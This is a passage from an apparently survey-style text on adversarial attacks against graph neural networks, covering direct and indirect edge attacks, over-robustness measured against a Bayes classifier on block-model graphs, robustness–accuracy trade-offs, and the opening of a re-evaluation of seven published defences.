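Attacking a node's neighbours can change its prediction, but this does less damage than attacking the node directly. On Cora-ML, the indirect attack lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points, compared with 89 for the direct one. Even adding random edges to the target did more harm than carefully chosen changes around it. On the blog network, the indirect attack had very little effect. Blogs there have 27 links on average, compared with about six for papers in Cora-ML and fewer than four in CiteSeer, so five neighbours controlled by an attacker provide only a small part of the evidence. The graphs differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if pooling evidence from neighbours protects a prediction.

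An indirect attacker also needs to know more of the graph than a direct one. When Zügner and colleagues showed the attacker only the part of the graph closest to the target, a direct attack was effective with 10% of the nodes, while an indirect attack needed about 75% of the nodes and had to make more changes.

These attacks do not seem to depend on retraining. Günnemann reports evasion attacks on a fixed GCN on Cora-ML in which the attacker could change only edges, with a budget of half the target's degree. Direct attacks could still change almost every prediction, and a large fraction of the nodes was vulnerable to indirect attacks.

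### How far a high degree protects a node

Zügner and colleagues also grouped the targets by degree. After a direct attack, the network still correctly classified 0.3% of the targets with one to five links and 5% of those with more than 100. Well-connected nodes are harder to attack, so the attack was allowed more changes on them: five for a node with three links and 102 for one with 100. The small difference in accuracy therefore understates the protection that extra neighbours give.

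A simplified classifier shows how much this matters. Suppose that every node has a score, positive for one class and negative for the other, and that the classifier averages a node's score with those of its neighbours. A node and its two neighbours have scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, so the average is 0.4. If the attacker links the node to one with a score of −2.0, the average becomes

$$\frac{0.4+0.5+0.3-2.0}{4}=-0.2,$$

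and the predicted label flips. Now take a node with 20 neighbours, where the 21 scores also average 0.4. The same new neighbour lowers the average only to $(8.4-2.0)/22\approx0.29$, and the label stays.

In general, suppose that a node and its $d$ neighbours have an average score of $m$, and the attacker adds $k$ neighbours with scores of $-s$. The label flips when $ks>(d+1)m$, which means

$$k>\frac{(d+1)\,m}{s}.$$

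The prediction for the node with 20 neighbours changes after five additions. Pooling therefore protects a prediction, and the number of changes the attacker needs grows in proportion to the degree. A budget that grows at the same rate cancels this protection. With $d+2$ changes, the attacker always succeeds here if they can find enough nodes whose scores are at least as far below zero as the current average is above it. After that many additions, the attacker has chosen more than half of the node's neighbours, so it is doubtful whether the original label is still correct.

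Results are more informative when the attack budget is fixed. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2018 choice of targets, which many later papers copied, can under-represent high-degree nodes and so inflate the success of attacks. They used 50 targets per run, including the 10 with the highest degree and the 10 with the lowest, and tuned each network before attacking it. With a single change on Cora, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 30% of the targets when the model was fixed and 33% when it was retrained on the altered graph. A simple attack that picks edges partly at random, using degrees and features but no model, reached 13% and 15%.

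These figures are far below the near-total success of 2018, but they are still high for one change. Poisoning did slightly better than evasion, which is a little surprising because the attacker cannot foresee the retrained weights. One possible reason is that retraining changes some borderline predictions even without an attack.

### Why harmful edges join unlike nodes

If the attacker in the two-neighbour example had instead removed the link to the neighbour with a score of 0.5, the average would have been 0.35 and the label would have stayed the same. Removing an existing neighbour takes away only a modest amount of evidence, so it changes the average less than adding a neighbour with a strongly opposing score can. A median would be less affected by the added neighbour than an average, since the median of 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and −2.0 is 0.35.

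In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how much damage an attacker can do by only deleting edges. The attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target, and they tried every such deletion, so no other search method could have done more damage. The accuracy of a GCN fell from 81.0% to 70.7% on Cora, from 71.6% to 62.5% on CiteSeer, and from 88.7% to 85.2% on a graph of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards. On Cora, deleting a single edge could therefore overturn about one in eight of the correct predictions. The results are not directly comparable with those of Ngo and colleagues, because the targets differ, but they are consistent with the idea that an attacker who can also add edges does more damage.

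Most of these graphs are homophilous, so a GNN trained on them learns to treat a neighbour's features as evidence about the node itself. An attacker can exploit this by linking the target to a node of another class. Günnemann reports that Nettack tends to link the target to low-degree nodes on the periphery of the graph whose features differ from the target's. A low degree helps because a GCN gives such neighbours more weight. When Nettack removes edges, it tends to cut off high-degree neighbours. Günnemann warns that these patterns come from Nettack alone and that other attacks may follow different ones. In a follow-up study, a model trained to pick harmful edges from such patterns often succeeded on unseen graphs, but did not match Nettack.

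Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, proved part of this for a simplified case. They assume a two-layer linear network, features that give a noisy signal of the class, and the same mix of classes among every node's neighbours. If links within a class are more common than chance, a single change can increase the attacker's loss only by making the graph less homophilous, which means adding an edge between classes or removing one within a class. Such a change does not always increase the loss, since many edges between classes do no harm. They also proved that, in this setting, changing the target's own edges does more damage than an indirect change, which agrees with the 2018 results.

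In a heterophilous graph, where linked nodes usually have different labels, the class of node an attacker should link to the target depends on that node's degree. A new neighbour with few links contributes mainly its own features, so the attacker still does best with a node of another class. A new neighbour with many links also brings in the features of its own neighbours, most of which belong to other classes, so linking the target to a well-connected node of the same class can do harm. The conditions for this are narrow. With five classes and a target that has ten links, the theorem requires a new neighbour with at least seven links and a graph where fewer than about 13% of links stay within a class, compared with 20% by chance.

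Zhu and colleagues then ran Nettack with one change per target. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, all but one of the 424 effective changes added an edge, and all of them reduced the graph's homophily. The other two graphs, a Facebook network and a network of patents, have little or no homophily. Only 50% and 65% of the new edges there joined nodes with different true labels, but all of them joined nodes to which a GCN assigned different labels. Nearly all of the new neighbours had one or two links, so the exception for well-connected nodes rarely applied. To mislead the network, a new neighbour only needs a predicted label different from the target's, whatever its true label is.

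This suggested processing a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. A GCN averages the two together, so new neighbours dilute the only evidence that an attack on edges cannot change. GraphSAGE, which keeps them separate, classified 37% of the Cora targets correctly after poisoning with a budget equal to the target's degree, compared with 18% for the GCN. Both reached about 82% on clean data. However, Zhu and colleagues computed the changes on a GCN-like stand-in, so GraphSAGE may have benefited because the attack was designed for a different network.

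On CiteSeer and the patent data, an ordinary neural network that ignored the links did better under targeted attack than every GNN in the comparison. The SVM without links had likewise overtaken the ordinary Markov network. Using a targeted node's links can therefore work worse than ignoring them when the attacker can make as many changes as the node has links.

### Separate graphs as a control

If dependence between samples explained all of this vulnerability, GNNs should be robust when they classify separate graphs. That task serves as a control because each graph is an independent sample.

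Dai and colleagues generated 15,000 random graphs and trained a GNN to tell whether a graph has one, two or three connected components (separate pieces with no edges between them). A computer can count the components exactly, so they could discard any edge change that altered the correct answer, a check that is impossible on a citation graph. For graphs of 40 to 50 nodes and a network with four rounds of aggregation, random changes reduced accuracy from 97.5% to 82.8%. A genetic algorithm, which kept and recombined the most damaging sets of changes, reduced it to 53.7% using only the network's output probabilities.

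They also trained an attack by reinforcement learning on one set of graphs, then applied it to new graphs without querying the classifier. Accuracy on the new graphs fell from 98.7% to 58.0%. The classifier evidently makes similar mistakes on independent graphs.

Counting components is an artificial task that depends on edges more than most, but *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch et al., 2024) reports similar weaknesses on real collections of separate graphs, including online discussion threads and the spread of news stories. Graph transformers let every node use information from every other node directly, and many of them use the graph's structure to weight that information. If the weights depend on shortest paths, one new edge can change the distances between many pairs of nodes at once. On the news graphs, the attacker added nodes, and changing 2% of the edges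 this way could halve a model's accuracy. Some transformers were more fragile than ordinary GNNs.

Dependence between samples therefore does not cause the sensitivity to small changes in edges. Dependence lets an attacker change a prediction indirectly, through a node's neighbours, and add evidence to a sample by linking it to existing samples, without having to forge any features.

### Indirect attacks on features

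If the attacker cannot change any edges, controlling the target matters much less. Take a target with two neighbours that have no other links. With the GCN's weights, the target's own features reach it with a total weight of

$$[\hat A^2]_{tt}=\frac19+\frac16+\frac16\approx0.44,$$

because some of them travel to a neighbour and back. The features of each neighbour have a weight of

$$[\hat A^2]_{tu}=\frac{1}{\sqrt6}\Big(\frac13+\frac12\Big)\approx0.34.$$

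Changing a word in a neighbour has 77% of the effect of changing the same word in the target. If the target had 20 such neighbours, the share would drop to about 18%, so having many neighbours also protects the target against this attack.

Mafi and colleagues tested both routes with an attack that starts from these weights and with Nettack restricted to changing features. They used 40 correctly classified targets per dataset and repeated the experiment five times. When the attacker could change five words, their attack succeeded on 23% of the Cora targets directly and on 19% through neighbours, while Nettack succeeded on 19.5% and 16.5%. On CiteSeer, their attack succeeded on 19.5% directly and 15.5% through neighbours. In the 2018 experiment, where the attacker could also change edges, the direct attack was far stronger than the indirect one. So most of the direct attack's advantage seems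 to come from choosing the target's neighbours, which an attacker cannot do against a model that classifies each item separately.

Attacks through a node's neighbours are a natural threat where edges are hard to forge. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) studies an attacker who alters the features of a limited number of other sensors but leaves the target sensor untouched.

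### Attacks that work on several models

Researchers already knew that adversarial examples made for one image classifier often fool another. Nettack tests the same kind of transfer on graphs, since it computes its changes on the linear stand-in without using the network under attack. Zügner and colleagues also tried the altered graphs on the Column Network, another neural network that combines information from neighbours, and on DeepWalk, which ignores features and represents nodes by the random walks that pass through them.

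After direct attacks on Cora-ML, the share of targets classified correctly fell from 84% to 17% for the Column Network and from 82% to 2% for DeepWalk. Attacks transferred less reliably on the blogs, where the Column Network still classified 47% correctly and DeepWalk's accuracy rose from 63% to 91% after the indirect attack. Transfer was also limited for the robust Markov network, which a GCN attack barely affected.

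The work of Mafi and colleagues suggests when to expect transfer for attacks on features. They call their result on the best feature attack against a linearised GCN the separation principle, because it splits the attack into a graph factor and a weight factor. With a total budget $\gamma$ on the squared changes, the best attack is

$$\Delta X=\sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\;w^{\top},\qquad g_v=\sqrt{d_v+1},$$

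where $w$ is the direction in feature space to which the combined weights respond most strongly. The vector $g$ appears because aggregation leaves it unchanged. At node $v$, one round gives

$$\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{\sqrt{d_u+1}}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}=\frac{d_v+1}{\sqrt{d_v+1}}=\sqrt{d_v+1}.$$

In a connected graph, any other pattern of changes across the nodes weakens as the network averages over neighbours. The factor $g$ is therefore the same for any number of layers. An attacker can find $g$ without knowing anything about the model, but needs a trained network to find $w$. An attack computed on one network should therefore work on another to the extent that both have learned similar directions $w$.

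Mafi and colleagues computed the attack on a GCN and applied it to four other kinds of GNN. On Cora-ML and PubMed, which have continuous features, the others lost 97% to 104% as much accuracy as the GCN. On Cora and CiteSeer, whose binary features record whether each word is present, they lost only 20% to 73% as much as the GCN. Mafi and colleagues' explanation is that networks trained on binary features do not share $w$.

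That can only be part of the explanation. PGD, which also used the GCN's weights, transferred about as well on continuous features and much better on binary ones, where 64% to 92% of the damage carried over. It also reduced the GCN's own accuracy on Cora by 23 points, compared with 17 for the formula. The formula gives the largest shift in the outputs of a linearised network, which does not necessarily cause the most errors in a real one.

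The theorem does not cover changes to edges, and no similar formula explains why attacks that change edges transfer from one network to another. The best available explanation is that the networks have all learned to rely on homophily, the tendency of neighbouring nodes to be alike, so they are vulnerable to the same misleading neighbours.

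## When a small change to the links changes the correct label

In the 2018 experiments, Nettack could add more links to a target node than the node already had. If an attacker links a genetics paper mostly to papers on neural networks, and a classifier then labels it a neural networks paper, that label is not clearly wrong. Researchers who count such cases as successful attacks rely on an assumption from image research that a small change doesn't alter the correct label. That assumption sometimes fails even for images.

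### Altered digits that people relabel

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to MNIST's handwritten digits that alter the correct label but not the model's prediction, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. Their algorithm took a digit, found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

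When each pixel could change by at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), people relabelled 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of those altered by hand. One published defence has a certificate, a proof that it classifies at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of that size. Its predictions matched the original labels on 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, but they matched people's labels on only 63% of those digits and on 12% of the ones altered by hand. The proof still holds, because it counts a prediction as correct when it matches the original label.

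Robust training made this problem worse. On the digits that people relabelled at the 0.4 limit, an undefended network matched their labels in 51% of cases, and the robust networks did so in 8% to 27%. Networks trained to withstand larger changes matched people's labels less often, and even training against changes of about 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already pointed out, for linear classifiers, that resisting small changes and responding to meaningful ones are separate properties. The largest singular value of the weight matrix determines how far a small change can move the output, while the null space contains the changes that do not move it.

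### A graph whose best labels can be computed

Nobody can run the same study on a citation graph, which people cannot judge by eye. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, therefore generated graphs from a known random process, the contextual stochastic block model. It adds nodes one at a time:

1. A fair coin decides the node's class.
2. The node's features come from a normal distribution centred on $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The two centres are $K$ standard deviations apart.
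3. The node links to each earlier node with probability $p$ if the two share a class and $q$ if they do not.

$K$ controls how much the features reveal about a node's class. The best guess from the features alone is right 50.8% of the time at $K=0.1$ and 99.3% of the time at $K=5$. Gosch and colleagues used 1,000 nodes, $p=0.63\%$ and $q=0.15\%$, which gives a node about 3.2 neighbours in its own class and 0.7 in the other, almost exactly as in Cora. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) also uses this model, to examine how close GNNs come to the best possible performance on it.

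Because the process is known, so is the best possible classifier, usually called the Bayes classifier, which picks the class that is more probable given everything observed. Suppose a new node joins a graph whose other labels are known. Let $x$ be its features, $s$ the number of its neighbours in class A and $o$ the number in class B, and let $\mu$ be the centre of class A. With a standard deviation of 1, the log-odds of class A are

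$$\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}\;\approx\;2\,\mu\cdot x\;+\;(s-o)\,\ln\frac{p}{q},\qquad \ln\frac{0.63}{0.15}=\ln 4.2\approx1.44.$$

Each missing link also contributes evidence, but only about 0.005, and these contributions nearly cancel when the classes are of similar size. The total favours A if it is positive and B if it is negative.

Suppose a node has two neighbours, both in class A, and its own features are exactly at the centre of class A. At $K=1$ the features contribute $K^2/2=0.5$, so the log-odds are $0.5+2\times1.44\approx3.4$, which gives class A a probability of 97%. Adding an edge to a node in class B lowers the log-odds to 1.9, and a second such edge lowers them to 0.5. A third lowers them to −0.9, which gives class A a probability of 28%. Class B is now more probable, so a classifier that changes its prediction from A to B at this point is making the best prediction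 available.

Gosch and colleagues prove that removing a link within a class shifts the log-odds exactly as much as adding one between classes, and that it doesn't matter which node of the other class the attacker picks. The earlier attacks showed, however, that both the type of change and the choice of neighbour matter for a GCN. The Bayes classifier adds up evidence from the neighbours' labels, which an ordinary GCN does not receive as input.

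### Adversarial and over-robust examples

With the Bayes classifier as a reference, one can separate two kinds of failure. Write $f$ for the classifier under test, $g$ for the reference, $G$ for the clean graph and $G'$ for an altered graph within the attacker's budget. Both definitions require that $f$ and $g$ agree on the target $v$ in the clean graph, $f(G)_v=g(G)_v$, since otherwise $f$ has made an ordinary mistake. The altered graph is then

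- adversarial if $g(G')_v=g(G)_v$ but $f(G')_v\ne g(G)_v$;
- over-robust if $g(G')_v\ne g(G)_v$ but $f(G')_v=g(G)_v$.

A classifier that gives every node the same label shows why both are necessary. Its predictions never change, so it has no adversarial examples and is perfectly robust by the usual measure. But if it classified a node correctly at first, every change that alters the node's correct label produces an over-robust example.

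Gosch and colleagues then measured how often common budgets include graphs in which a node's correct label has changed. They connected each test node to a given number of nodes from the other class and checked whether the Bayes decision changed. The table shows the percentage of nodes for which it did. The top row gives the accuracy of the best guess from features alone.

| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
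|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from features alone | 59.0 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Label changed after 1 edge | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| After 2 edges | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| After 3 edges | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| After as many edges as the degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| After the degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The last two edges matter so much because they break a tie. If all of a node's neighbours belong to its own class and the attacker adds equally many from the other class, the links cancel out and the features alone determine the correct label. With two more edges, the links favour the other class by 2.88 in log-odds, which the features rarely outweigh at $K=1$.

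The bottom row uses the budget of the original Nettack experiments. Its 99.4% is the share of nodes for which some graph within that budget has a new correct label. It is not the share of Nettack's successes that were invalid, because an attack that needs only one or two edges often succeeds well before the correct label changes. But the table does rule out training a classifier to resist every change within such a budget. At $K=1$, a classifier that withstands any three changes would be wrong on 47% of these altered graphs.

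### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

To see how real networks behave, Gosch and colleagues trained several GNNs on the generated graphs and attacked nodes that joined later. For each node they counted how many changed edges a prediction withstood, divided by the node's degree, and averaged the results. Call this $R(f)$, and let $R(f,g)$ be the same average when only changes that preserve the label count. The over-robust share is

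$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

Suppose a model's prediction for a node stays the same under changes equal to 80% of the node's edges, but the correct label stays the same only up to 60%. A quarter of the measured robustness is then over-robustness, meaning the model keeps its prediction after the correct label has changed.

Over-robustness was highest under an attack designed to be weak, which links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. The Bayes classifier treats these nodes like any other neighbours of that class, but a GCN treats them like neighbours of the target's own class, so its prediction tends to stay the same. With a budget equal to the target's degree and $K=0.5$, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness.

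The remedy they tested is label propagation, which passes known labels along the edges. Let the rows of $Y$ hold the known labels, with the network's own predictions for nodes that have none. Starting from some estimate $F$, the procedure repeats

$$F\leftarrow\alpha\,D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}F+(1-\alpha)\,Y,$$

where $D$ contains the degrees and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the neighbours get. Applied to the GCN's predictions, it reduced the over-robust share to 20.9%. The strength of the attack made an even larger difference, as these percentages for $K=0.5$ show:

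| Attack | GCN | GCN with label propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the most similar nodes of the other class | 30.3 | 20.9 |
| Links to random nodes of the other class | 29.2 | 20.0 |
| Nettack | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| Gradient attack on the network itself | 7.6 | 1.9 |

A strong attack usually changes the prediction before the correct label changes, so it reveals little over-robustness, where the prediction stays the same even though the correct label has changed. The same GCN can therefore be too sensitive to some edges and not sensitive enough to others. Random links gave almost the same result as the weak attack, so over-robustness does not depend on a contrived choice of neighbours.

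Much of this over-robustness may come from missing information, however. At $K=0.5$ the features provide little information about a node's class, and the GCN classified only 71.5% of clean test nodes correctly, compared with 90.3% for the Bayes classifier. If a network cannot infer a new neighbour's class, the added link provides no basis for changing the prediction. Label propagation supplies that class information and raised the GCN's clean accuracy to 86.1%. At $K=2$, where the features are more informative, the GCN's over-robust share was 14.1% under the weak attack and below 1% under Nettack.

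Over-robustness can also distort comparisons between models. When the attack added random links, label propagation on its own was by far the least robust method on the usual measure. After a correction for changed labels, it was the most robust for $K\le0.5$. When the attack was strong, the correction hardly changed the rankings. Gosch and colleagues take this as reassuring for robustness tests on real graphs, provided that the attacks are strong and preferably adapted to each model. They also scored each method by the harmonic mean of its adversarial robustness and the share of its robustness that is legitimate. The best method on this score depended on $K$ but was never a plain GNN. It was label propagation, a network that ignores links altogether, or that same network followed by label propagation.

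The block model is simpler than most real networks. It has two classes and lacks the few very well-connected nodes that many real graphs contain. Gosch and colleagues repeated the measurement on a growth model in which new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, and found comparable over-robustness.

### The evidence from Cora-ML

The process that generates a real citation graph is unknown, so nobody can compute the Bayes decision. Gosch and colleagues looked for indirect evidence on Cora-ML. They trained a GCN, added test papers afterwards, and linked each one to more and more papers from a single wrong class, again choosing those that looked most similar to it. They repeated this for every wrong class and reported the largest number of links that could be added from any one class without changing the prediction.

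Most predictions withstood several times as many new links as the paper originally had. For papers with one link, the median was more than ten new links. On the block model, however, when links matter for the classification ($K\le3$), the correct label changes on average after at most as many changes as the node has links. Label propagation's predictions flipped after less than half as many changes as the GCN's, although its accuracy was only slightly lower (84.0% compared with 87.1%). Adding label propagation to the GCN reduced the most extreme robustness and kept accuracy at 86.7%. When only about 5% of the papers had labels for training, the GCN was even more robust, and its predictions for papers with one link withstood more than 40 changes on average.

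This fits over-robustness but does not establish it, and Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness a conjecture for the most robust predictions. A paper's words may settle its topic so clearly that ten misleading links should not matter. At $K=5$ on the block model, even altering as many links as a node's degree plus two changes the correct label for only 9.1% of nodes. The robustness also looks higher because it is measured against the wrong class that the prediction resisted longest. Deciding the question would require people to judge papers with altered reference lists, or some other independent estimate of how much links should count for a paper with given words.

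### Looking for changes that preserve the label

Without a reference classifier, researchers have tried to restrict attackers to changes that seem harmless. Gosch and colleagues show that Nettack's condition on the degree distribution guarantees little. An attacker can take an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ in one class and an edge between $u$ and $v$ in the other, and replace them with edges from $i$ to $v$ and from $u$ to $j$. Every node keeps its degree, but both new edges connect different classes. By repeating this, the attacker can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one without changing any degrees. In their growth model, Gosch and colleagues measured almost the same over-robustness with or without Nettack's degree test.

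*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a condition on similarity instead. Chen and colleagues studied attackers who add new nodes to the graph without changing existing ones. As the attacker optimises the new nodes' features, the nodes become less like their targets, so a simple defence that ignores links between dissimilar nodes can remove them. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the attack's objective to reward new nodes that resemble their neighbours. The resulting attacks got past these defences, which makes the condition useful for testing them.

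Passing a similarity test does not ensure that the correct label stays the same, at least when the attacker adds links between existing nodes. The weak attack of Gosch and colleagues would generally pass such a test, because it picks nodes of the other class that look like the target. In a large enough graph, it can find enough of these nodes to change the correct label before the similarity drops noticeably.

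Tramèr and colleagues give a general reason to expect such difficulties. If some distance measure put any two inputs with the same correct label closer together than any two with different labels, one could classify every input correctly by finding its nearest labelled example. Constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task. Conditions on degrees or similarity are much easier to check, so they can only be approximations.

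Later work has addressed this problem but not settled it. *AHSG* (2024) argues that neither a budget nor conditions on graph properties preserve what it calls a graph's primary semantics, and it uses information from a GNN's hidden layers to look for attacks that do. If GNNs are over-robust, this information may be unreliable for that purpose. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes a new measure of how noticeable an attack is and limits both this measure and the number of changes. The measure concerns detection and does not establish whether the label is still correct.

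Most definitions still rely on a budget alone. In 2026, Bahi describes an attack as a search for the most damaging graph within a budget. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) checks whether a prediction stays the same for every graph within limits on the changes, with no condition on the correct label. Its guarantee could therefore cover graphs on which the prediction should change, as happened with the certified digit classifier. The method lets users specify which edges are open to attack, so someone who knows that certain links define a node's class could exclude them. Local budgets, which some adversarial training methods also use, help in a cruder way. In the block model, the number of changes the Bayes decision withstands grows roughly in proportion to a node's degree, which suggests scaling local budgets with degree.

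### Which label counts as correct

A more basic objection is that changing the links doesn't change the label. In the block model, a coin toss decides each node's class before the edges are drawn, and no attacker can undo it. Similarly, a genetics paper remains a genetics paper when someone inserts false citations into a database. The attack changes which class would be most probable for a node with those features and links if the graph had arisen naturally.

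Research on community detection, which recovers groups of nodes from the links, treats the original labels as correct. *Optimal Robust Community Detection* (2026) studies the same block model without features and tries to recover the labels that nodes had before an adversary corrupted the graph. Earlier efficient algorithms that tolerate corruption either fell short of the best possible accuracy or reached it only in the limit of a very strong signal. The 2026 paper aims for the best possible accuracy whenever $d\lambda^2>1$, where $d$ is the average degree and $\lambda$ measures how strongly links favour the same class. The edge probabilities of Gosch and colleagues give $d\approx3.9$ and $\lambda\approx0.62$, so $d\lambda^2\approx1.5$, which is within this range but far from the strong-signal limit.

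The two views can be reconciled because a classifier has to give the same answer for the same graph, however the graph came about. In the worked example, the node with two neighbours in class A and three in class B belongs to class B in 72% of the cases that arise naturally. A classifier that keeps predicting class A will usually be wrong if attacks are rare, but if most such graphs come from attackers, that prediction is sensible and what Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness is a good defence. But in their own example, an attacker takes over an honest user's account and tries to stay undetected. The node's behaviour really has changed, so an unchanged prediction means the attack has worked.

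### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

The same question about the correct label underlies a dispute over independent data. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training can improve accuracy when training images are scarce but reduces it when they are plentiful. To show that this loss of accuracy might be unavoidable, they constructed a simple distribution. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One feature equals $y$ with probability 0.95, and $d$ further features each equal $\eta y$ plus normal noise with standard deviation 1.

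With $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, each weak feature alone barely predicts the label, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by $2\eta$ can make the weak features look as though they came from the other class. If $d=10{,}000$, the shift is only 0.06 per feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on clean data has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on clean data is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack. One that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. More data would not help, because even the Bayes classifier is not robust here.

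Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, attributed the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to the usual definition of adversarial error. That definition penalises a classifier for changing its label within the attacker's reach, even where the correct label has changed too. They counted a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier still assigns the original label, a condition that Gosch and colleagues later adapted to graphs. If the reference is a Bayes classifier, any classifier that minimises ordinary error plus a multiple of this adversarial error is itself a Bayes classifier, so there is no trade-off. The usual definition gives the same result if some Bayes classifier never changes its decision within the attacker's reach. If no such Bayes classifier exists, putting enough weight on robustness under the usual definition lowers accuracy.

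In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier that uses the weak features well has such a margin. Those features contribute 18 to the log-odds on average, against about 2.9 from the first feature, and the attack turns the 18 into −18. The attack therefore nearly always changes the label that a Bayes classifier would give, but it is a real attack if the reference is a person who uses only the first feature, because that person's label stays the same. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off can return when the reference is not a Bayes classifier. Both theorems are right, but they define the correct label differently. For photographs, most people would say that human judgement determines the correct label, which favours Tsipras and colleagues if networks gain accuracy from patterns that people ignore.

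Even under the usual definition, robustness may reduce accuracy on clean data by different amounts. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which several classifiers are equally good under attack but differ in their accuracy on clean data, so choosing the most accurate of them could reduce the loss.

Gosch and colleagues proved a version of the no-trade-off theorem for graphs. Let $L(f)$ be the expected error on a new node, $L_{\text{adv}}$ the probability that an attacker can find an adversarial example for it, and $L_{\text{over}}$ the probability of finding an over-robust one. They consider

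$$\min_{f\in\mathcal H}\;L(f)+\lambda\big(\lambda_1L_{\text{adv}}(f,g)+\lambda_2L_{\text{over}}(f,g)\big),$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of classifiers to choose from and the weights are not negative. If $g$ is a Bayes classifier and $\mathcal H$ contains one, every solution is a Bayes classifier, whatever the weights.

The proof starts from the fact that a Bayes classifier makes the same decisions as the reference, apart from ties, which have probability zero. It therefore changes its prediction exactly when the correct label changes, and both robustness terms are zero. Any classifier that decides differently on a set of graphs with positive probability has a higher expected error, and its robustness terms cannot offset this because they are never negative. The proof never uses independence between samples, so it carries over easily from images. The result is also close to a matter of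 definition, since robustness is measured against the best classifier.

The converse fails, since robustness in this sense does not guarantee accuracy. A classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes decision has the highest possible error rate, but it has no adversarial or over-robust examples because both definitions require a correct prediction on the clean graph.

The theorem's conditions leave out much of what makes graphs difficult. It covers one node that joins a fully labelled graph after training, so it does not apply to an attacker who must divide a budget among many nodes or who alters the training data. It also requires the set of classifiers to include a Bayes classifier. On the block model, that classifier uses the labels of a node's neighbours, whereas a standard GNN predicts from features and edges alone. At $K=1$, the Bayes classifier correctly classified about 91.7%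 of the test nodes, a GCN about 81.2%, and a GCN with label propagation about 87.6%.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the robust classifier, and near-optimal accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. For independent data, Suggala and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose error is within two percentage points of the Bayes classifier's, which is the lowest possible, but which an attacker can fool on at least 95% of inputs without changing the correct label. The experiments with label propagation on graphs are more encouraging. Label propagation reduced over-robustness without lowering accuracy and, as long as the links mattered, often made predictions harder to attack.

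## Seven graph defences tested again with attacks designed against them

By 2022, researchers had published dozens of methods that, unlike label propagation, were designed to stop attackers. Experience with image classifiers gave good reason to doubt that there had been as much progress as a quick reading of their papers suggested.

The strongest known attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the true value can be much lower. Certificates give a lower bound. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial images by designing attacks for them. Soon afterwards, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven of nine defences. Those seven had made gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Image researchers now expect a new defence to withstand adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against it. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues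 (2022) point out in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that almost nobody who proposed a robust GNN had run such a test.

### What the defences change

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by method and picked seven that cover the main approaches, usually the most cited of each kind. They chose the seven before running any experiments, so they could not have selected the ones that broke. They left out adversarial training, partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would take a great deal of computation.

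| Defence | Part it changes | Intended mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | graph | Deletes links between nodes whose features overlap too little |
| SVD-GCN | graph | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the broad pattern of links and drops the fine detail, where Nettack's changes tend to lie |
| ProGNN | graph | Learns a new adjacency matrix along with the network's weights, and favours one that is sparse, low-rank, close to the original and links similar nodes |
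| GRAND | training | Blanks out the features of random nodes and trains the network to give the same prediction each time |
| GNNGuard | architecture | Weights neighbours in each layer by their similarity to the node and drops the least similar |
| RGCN | architecture | Describes each node by a normal distribution and gives less weight to features with high variance |
| Soft-Median-GDC | architecture | Replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median |

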